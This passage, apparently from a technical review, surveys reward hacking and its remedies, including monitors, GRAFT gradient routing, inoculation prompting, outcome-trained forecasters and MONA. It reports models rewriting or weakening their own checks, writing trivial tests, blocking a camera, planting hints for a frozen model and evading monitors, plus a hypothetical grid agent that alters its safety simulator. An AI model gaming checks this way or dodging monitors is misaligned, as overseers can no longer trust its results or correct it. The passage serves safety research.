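A developer can collect new labels on the current policy's behavior and retrain the surrogate, instead of holding the policy near the old data. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that this would help, though they didn't test it. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues list annotation and long-term maintenance among the main costs. Wang and colleagues write that when a policy and its evaluator repeatedly adapt to each other, they often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

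People can judge a new policy's answers within days, but a label based on a real outcome may arrive too late to describe the current policy. Suppose the subscription service updates its policy every week and measures retention after 60 days. Version 0 runs from day 0 to day 6, version 1 from day 7 to day 13, and so on. When version 9 starts on day 63, the newest customers with known outcomes joined on day 3, under version 0, so the newest labels are nine updates old. On day 67, the first results from version 1 arrive and the gap narrows to eight. On average, the gap is the delay divided by the time between updates, or 60/7 ≈ 8.6 updates.

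A policy can change a great deal in nine updates. If version 0 uses an exploit in 1% of its decisions and each update doubles the odds of using it, version 9 uses it in 84%. When version 9 starts, the newest labels still come from version 0, so the exploit has little influence on the retrained surrogate. An exploit that first appears in version 1 is worse, because no labelled examples of it exist at that point.

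Updating once every 30 days would cut the gap to two updates, and making each update smaller would keep old labels relevant for longer. Both changes slow the policy's learning, which the surrogate was meant to speed up. A filter like Spotify's can use the part of the outcome that has already arrived, so it helps if an exploit does some of its damage early. Hindsight simulation removes the wait but replaces the real outcome with another prediction.

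### Tying the reward to real results

A developer who can check some results can mix them with the learned score:

reward = w·verified result + (1 − w)·learned score

The weight w has to be large enough that exploits lower the expected reward. Suppose an exploit raises the learned score from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the chance of passing the check from 50% to zero. It adds 0.4·(1 − w) to the expected reward and subtracts 0.5·w, so it raises the reward unless w is above 0.44. With GRPO, even a high weight can fail, as Rahman and colleagues' mixed reward did, because when every attempt in a group fails the check, only the learned score separates them.

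Multiplying the two parts avoids this, because a failed attempt then receives zero reward. But the policy also learns nothing from problems it never solves, where a learned score would have been most useful.

Liu and colleagues point out that verified rewards require problems with an accessible correct answer, and that many such rewards judge only the end result. The checker can also have loopholes. Cheng and colleagues' answer checker, for example, accepted repetitive responses. For the subscription service, the verified result is retention, so the system would again have to wait 60 days for feedback.

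A service can also keep a random share of customers on the starting policy as a comparison group. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 new customers each day go into this group. After 30 days, it has 15,000 customers and the new policy has 285,000. If about 29% of customers stay subscribed, a difference in retention of about 0.75 percentage points or more would be statistically significant. If the new policy's retention is one percentage point higher, the service loses about 150 subscribers that month by keeping the comparison group.

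The full result arrives on day 90 and covers several versions of the policy, so it can reveal a problem without identifying the behaviour that caused it. But it measures the outcome directly, so a policy cannot improve it by raising the surrogate alone. Facebook's two-year comparison also measured the outcome directly, and it revealed the harm from removing the company's quality rules.

### Confining cheating to parts that can be removed

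Many developers use a monitor, a program that reads each training attempt and flags cheating. If they subtract a penalty from the reward for flagged attempts, the monitor becomes part of the reward, and the policy can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, Anthropic's alignment blog, 2026) proposes a different use for the monitor, called GRAFT.

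GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the "forget" set, at double the usual strength. Other attempts update both sets. The monitor never changes the reward, so the policy gains no reward by evading it. Training also includes separate tasks with the forget set switched off, so that the model can work without it. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

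*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an arithmetic puzzle. Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returned its solution and the program that checked the solution, so it could cheat by changing the check. The monitor detected when the model rewrote the check to pass automatically, but couldn't detect when the model removed the rule about using each number once or swapped in an easier problem.

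With a penalty, the model stopped writing automatic passes and instead removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model wrote automatic passes in up to 38% of attempts during training, but deleting the forget set then cut all kinds of cheating to nearly zero. In a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. When the researchers ignored the monitor, updated both sets on every attempt, and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

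One likely reason undetected cheating didn't spread is that the model already got full reward from the detected method, so other methods couldn't earn it more. That can't explain the result of a second experiment, in which Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of recorded coding attempts. Half of the recordings contained cheating, but the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 test tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained only on honest recordings. Without that prompt, most methods led to little cheating, so those results couldn't show which method worked better. The researchers also ran each method only once.

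GRAFT can remove useful skills if the model stores them in the forget set, and a policy that only cheats during training produces no honest work to learn from. In six toy tasks, a 135-million-parameter model often learned the intended task less well with GRAFT than with a penalty. When the researchers left out practice without the forget set, performance fell almost to zero in two of those tasks. Ward and colleagues chose simple monitors with known blind spots and tasks where penalties were sure to fail, so the experiments don't show how often GRAFT would beat a penalty in ordinary training.

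An alternative that takes fewer resources is to tell the model to cheat during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the training prompts and leave it out afterwards. The method aims to teach the model to cheat only when asked. In the arithmetic puzzle, it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In a version where only half the prompts allowed cheating, it did as well as GRAFT.

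Monitors, like reward models, can become outdated as a policy changes. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a coding model's internal activity instead of its answers. The same monitor still detected cheating after reinforcement learning had made the model cheat more often. Using it to guide training reduced cheating and raised the rate of honest solutions, though longer training against the monitor could still teach a model to evade it.

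The remedies can't be ranked by their results, because the experiments used different tasks and measures. They also rest on different assumptions:

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it was tested on | Exploitation that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (Coste and colleagues) | Good policies lie near the starting one | A small chatbot | No fall in true reward at a weight of 0.2, but lower performance |
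| χ² penalty on visited states and actions (*Correlated Proxies*) | The proxy tracks the true reward at the start | Four simulated control tasks | No policy ended below its starting point at the best penalty strength |
| Ensemble with a small KL penalty (Coste and colleagues) | Reward models make different errors | A small chatbot | No fall in true reward, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared errors survive in ensembles |
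| Fresh labels (Gao and colleagues) | Labels arrive before the policy has moved far | A calculation only | Unknown |
| Learned score with some verified answers (Cheng and colleagues) | The checker is hard to fool | Mathematics problems | Repetitive responses that passed the checker |
| Comparison group (Facebook) | The company can wait for real outcomes | Changes to a live ranking system | All of it, until the results arrive |
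| GRAFT (Ward and colleagues) | A monitor catches some of the cheating | Puzzles, toy tasks and recorded coding attempts | Almost none in the puzzles |

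## Should a policy be trained on real outcomes or on an overseer's forecast?

Real outcomes arrive later than forecasts, but they correct mistaken ones, as when the subscription service finds that its second offer keeps 28% of customers instead of the predicted 36%. They also reward strategies that no overseer would have thought of. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A policy trained on those players' opinions would have learned to avoid it. The case for using forecasts even when outcomes are available is that a policy trained on outcomes can also learn to tamper with the way people measure them.

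### Training on past questions

Forecasting lets a designer train on outcomes without waiting, because thousands of past questions already have answers. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model this way. They used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and later added about 100,000 computer-generated questions. For each Polymarket question, they picked a date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability p and received the reward

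−(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error is the Brier score, and lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 earns −0.21 on average, a forecast of 0.5 earns −0.25 and a forecast of 1 earns −0.30, so the model does best by giving the true probability.

GRPO encourages overconfident forecasts when it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and two attempts forecast 0.9 and 1. Under squared-error scoring, the forecast of 1 scores better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so 0.9 is better on average. But after the division, the better-scoring forecast gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap. The forecast of 1 therefore gets the +1 nine times out of ten, and training pushes the model towards certainty. Without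 other safeguards, 39.3% of the GRPO model's forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. Leaving out the division cut this to 7.9%.

Turtel and colleagues tested the models on 1,265 questions, with every forecast dated after the last training question had resolved. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
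|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with GRPO, no division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is a related method that subtracts a baseline without dividing. Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. The lead over o1, a much larger model from 2024, is less certain because it was statistically significant only for the version that combined seven forecasts.

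In a simulation, the ReMax version bought one contract on every question, betting against the market price whenever it disagreed. It made $52 on a total cost of $433, while o1 made $39. If the market prices were right and the bets were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the profit. But related questions resolve together, so luck would typically move the total by more than that. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%.

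We can train a forecaster on past outcomes because its forecast doesn't affect the event, so we can compare any answer it gives with what happened. The subscription service's records show only what each customer did after the offer they received, so we can't tell from them what a different offer would have done. Old data therefore lets us train a forecaster without waiting for new outcomes, but usually not a policy whose actions change the outcome.

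Old questions are harder to use when a forecaster can search the web, because it may find the answers. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, filtered out information published after each question's cutoff date and trained a searching agent on more than 2,100 resolved questions. The agent scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is tiny, and if the score is calculated as in Turtel and colleagues' paper, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

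*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) prevents leaks by using questions that resolved only after training. Because those outcomes come too late to serve as rewards, the method uses scores against written criteria instead. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions and bases rewards on the actual outcomes, so the agent can't be rewarded until a question resolves.

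Another solution is to train on a better forecast instead of the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best available estimate of an event's true probability. A price is available immediately and is much less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome. But if the price implies a 70% chance when the true chance is 60%, a model trained on the price will learn to predict 70%, while one trained on many outcomes could learn to correct the market's error.

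### How MONA uses an overseer's forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose giving up that correction on purpose. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. For an action at step t, ordinary training without discounting maximises the expected value of

r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

where T is the last step. MONA maximises

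r_t + approval_t

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The researchers cut each episode into one-step episodes and train on each separately. The policy can still carry out a long plan, but it has to earn the reward for each step when it takes that step.

MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the policy gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. For example, a policy might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught. MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action gets a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and correct.

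Suppose a coding model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes.

| Strategy | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial tests, then a program that passes them | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Good tests, then an honest program | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easy. MONA compares only the first-step scores, 0.8 for trivial tests and 1.0 for good ones, so it favours good tests. It then trains the model to write the best program it can for them. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that trivial tests are part of a trick, as long as it scores them slightly lower. If it gave both sets of tests 1.0, MONA wouldn't favour either, and the choice would depend on the model's existing tendencies.

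A critic wouldn't solve this problem, because it would learn to predict the higher return that follows trivial tests. Correcting predictions against measured outcomes helps only if those outcomes are the ones the designer wants.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about what the policy has an incentive to control, meaning the things it could gain from controlling directly. Under ordinary training, an action can raise the return by influencing any later state or reward, so the incentive extends to the end of the episode. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the action's immediate result and the reward and approval for that action. Training doesn't credit the action with later rewards, so the policy gains nothing at this step by preparing to exploit them.

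The theorem doesn't make the approval safe. The policy still has an incentive to convince the overseer that an action will turn out well. It could also discover a multi-step hack by chance if the first step earns high approval, or it could have learned one before MONA training began.

### Tests in code and in a small grid

The researchers tried the tests-then-program task on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 649 programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Another copy of Gemini rated whether each test was valid and correct, but was not instructed to check whether the tests covered the problem. They ran each method ten times and gave both methods the same rewards.

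After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary model's programs often returned a constant. Its measured reward was higher than that of the MONA model, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

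This result probably depends on a preference that the researchers didn't ask for. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked why MONA wouldn't also produce trivial tests, since they are correct. Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, replied that the rater probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, and that the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considers the rater a fair stand-in for a person who finds ten identical tests odd without knowing why. The set-up was also artificial because Gemini could already solve such problems, so the prompt told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

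The second experiment used a four-by-four grid. The policy was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. It earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The policy could block the camera with one box first, then get both boxes into the hole and earn a second point. Ordinary training with PPO led to this hack in 91.5% of episodes and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath (2026) calculated these rates in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* from the original team's released data, so they aren't an independent replication.

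The overseer in this experiment was excellent, because MONA's approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. To imitate a worse overseer, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. The trained policy then did the task as intended less consistently, and training had to count rewards from several steps ahead for it to do well. Even with large errors, they could find a number of steps that gave good performance without hacking, but with too many steps the policy hacked again. A designer who can't recognise the hack would have trouble finding the right number.

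The researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the policy stopped doing so. This suggests that MONA changes the policy's incentives, as the theorem predicts, and doesn't only keep the policy from discovering the hack. A third experiment, on loan decisions, showed the same contrast between MONA and ordinary training.

### Observed, simulated and forecast outcomes

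The overseer's forecast could be more accurate if it took account of what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this by having a frozen model finish the task after the policy's first step, then using the final result as the approval. The hacking came back because the policy learned to put hints in its first step that influenced the frozen model, even though it no longer had to coordinate with its own later actions.

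The coding example shows why. Any competent programmer, including a frozen model, can pass trivial tests. Suppose the designer also has independent tests that the policy can't change. The program written for trivial tests passes 20% of these, and the one written for good tests passes 60%. The table compares five ways to reward the first step, all of which include the overseer's original score for the tests.

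| How the designer judges what comes next | Trivial tests | Good tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's forecast from reading the tests | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Observed pass rate on the policy's own tests | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Simulated pass rate on the policy's own tests | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Accurate market forecast of that pass rate | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Observed or simulated pass rate on independent tests | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The fourth row shows that a forecast can bring the hack back without anyone observing an outcome. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets, but warn that traders may notice a hack, expect it to score well and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. A forecaster trained on past outcomes, like Turtel and colleagues' model, could cause the same problem if the designer used it to predict a measure the policy can manipulate.

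The choice depends more on whether the policy can influence the measurement than on whether the outcome is real, simulated or forecast. If the policy can't influence the measurement, and the measurement captures what the designer wants, real outcomes are better because they correct errors. If the policy can influence it, an overseer who judges the action directly may be safer, provided the overseer can tell good plans from bad ones.

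This also helps to settle whether MONA conflicts with hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which raters see a simulated outcome before judging a chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback risks multi-step hacking, citing the experiment with the frozen model. But in that experiment, the policy could plant hints in its output for the frozen model to read. The chatbot can't do this in RLHS because Liang and colleagues' world model never receives the conversation.

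Hindsight simulation mainly targets misleading advice, a single-step hack that MONA doesn't prevent, while MONA mainly targets actions that set up later hacks. The chatbot had little opportunity to take such actions in Liang and colleagues' shopping tests. A designer could combine the methods by using simulated outcomes only where the policy's output can't affect how the simulator judges those outcomes.

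### What MONA can't prevent, and what it costs

In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Writing such a program takes only one step, so MONA didn't remove the incentive to do it. The researchers discouraged it with a penalty on long programs. A designer also has to decide what counts as a step. If a single step is long enough for the policy to disable a sensor and exploit its absence, MONA offers no protection against this.

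The overseer can also misjudge where an action will lead. Filan describes an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines an AI writing a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer approves the first paragraph because they expect the book to sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Myopic training would still reward this first step of a harmful plan. Lindner argues that, in general, a hack's first step must look at least as good as an honest one to earn approval, and that most such steps look strange. This argument is less reassuring when the policy supplies the information behind the forecast, as the chatbot did with the gardener's frost. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that letting the policy explain its actions before approval can make single-step hacking more likely.

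MONA can also prevent the policy from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's surprising move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. But MONA can do more than imitate an expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. This is because the policy picks the action at each step that would give the best expected result if the expert took over afterwards, and the expert's own choice is always among the options. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first. They present it as preparation for AI whose plans people can't evaluate.

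Heath tested approval from a trained model instead of a perfect overseer. He trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the policy showed no hacking but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He warns that a policy that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run.

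The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is preventing hacks the overseer doesn't know about. Heath's second classifier learned from examples labelled as hacking, so someone must already have known what the hack looked like. The main advantage claimed for MONA is that it works without that knowledge.

### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more general argument against training very capable AI on outcomes. It considers a reward that depends only on the outcome and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that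 the tests still pass. There are fewer outages, but the risk of a huge blackout grows.

They call performance catastrophic when its value falls below a threshold between two reference points. The higher point is the value of the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, which is roughly what we have if the AI does nothing useful. The other, much lower, is the value that results when a capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to those wishes.

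*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same authors, revises these reference points. The upper one is now the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and the lower one is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the upper point is 100 and the lower point is 0, an agent that leaves the world at 40 has destroyed 60% of the value between them. A robot that breaks a vase does harm but barely moves the world towards the lower point.

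The main theorem in the earlier paper gives the least information a reward must contain about the designer's true preferences if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p)·KL(threshold‖lower point)

Here p is the highest average probability, across possible outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. The KL divergence compares two yes-or-no events, one with probability equal to the threshold and the other with probability equal to the lower point plus a small addition for variability. It roughly measures the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because that outcome may be unattainable, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

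With a threshold of 0.5 and a lower point of 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each human comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit, so comparisons alone would take over two billion judgements, compared with 300,000 in Aouad and colleagues' experiment. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes. Developers train language models on far more human writing than that, and some of it also reveals what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes, but they assume, without measuring it, that identifying one safe outcome takes terabytes.

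The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would reveal nothing about whether a blackout on Tuesday is bad. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same value, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that the grouping changes little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all.

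That may often be wrong. Suppose a group contains ten billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The agent could then reach at least one of them more than 99.99% of the time, and the bound would fall from 2.3 billion bits to about 2.3. A power grid, for example, can keep running in an enormous number of ways, and an operator who can't manage one can usually manage another. The amount of information needed depends on how attainability varies within these groups, which the theorem does not specify.

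The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. A later paper by the same authors gives a reason to doubt this assumption, since people evolved to need the oxygen that the Earth already has. If more of the attainable outcomes are good than chance would predict, the theorem's bound doesn't directly apply.

Even if the assumptions hold, the danger comes from a fully capable agent that maximises the fixed reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is some reward containing very little information that an agent can optimise to do better than the upper reference point, provided a KL penalty limits the optimisation. This resembles Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which performance rose before it fell, but the theorem doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be.

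The result also doesn't apply to an objective that the designer keeps correcting. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from feedback as it acts. With delayed outcomes, those corrections would have to arrive before the agent did something irreversible. The theorem covers only rewards for outcomes, not MONA's approval of individual actions, so it neither supports MONA nor counts against it. Nor does it cover most deployed AI systems, whose developers stop training early and then freeze them. Such a system no longer explicitly maximises its training reward, though Marklund and colleagues note that it might still behave as if it were pursuing a fixed goal.
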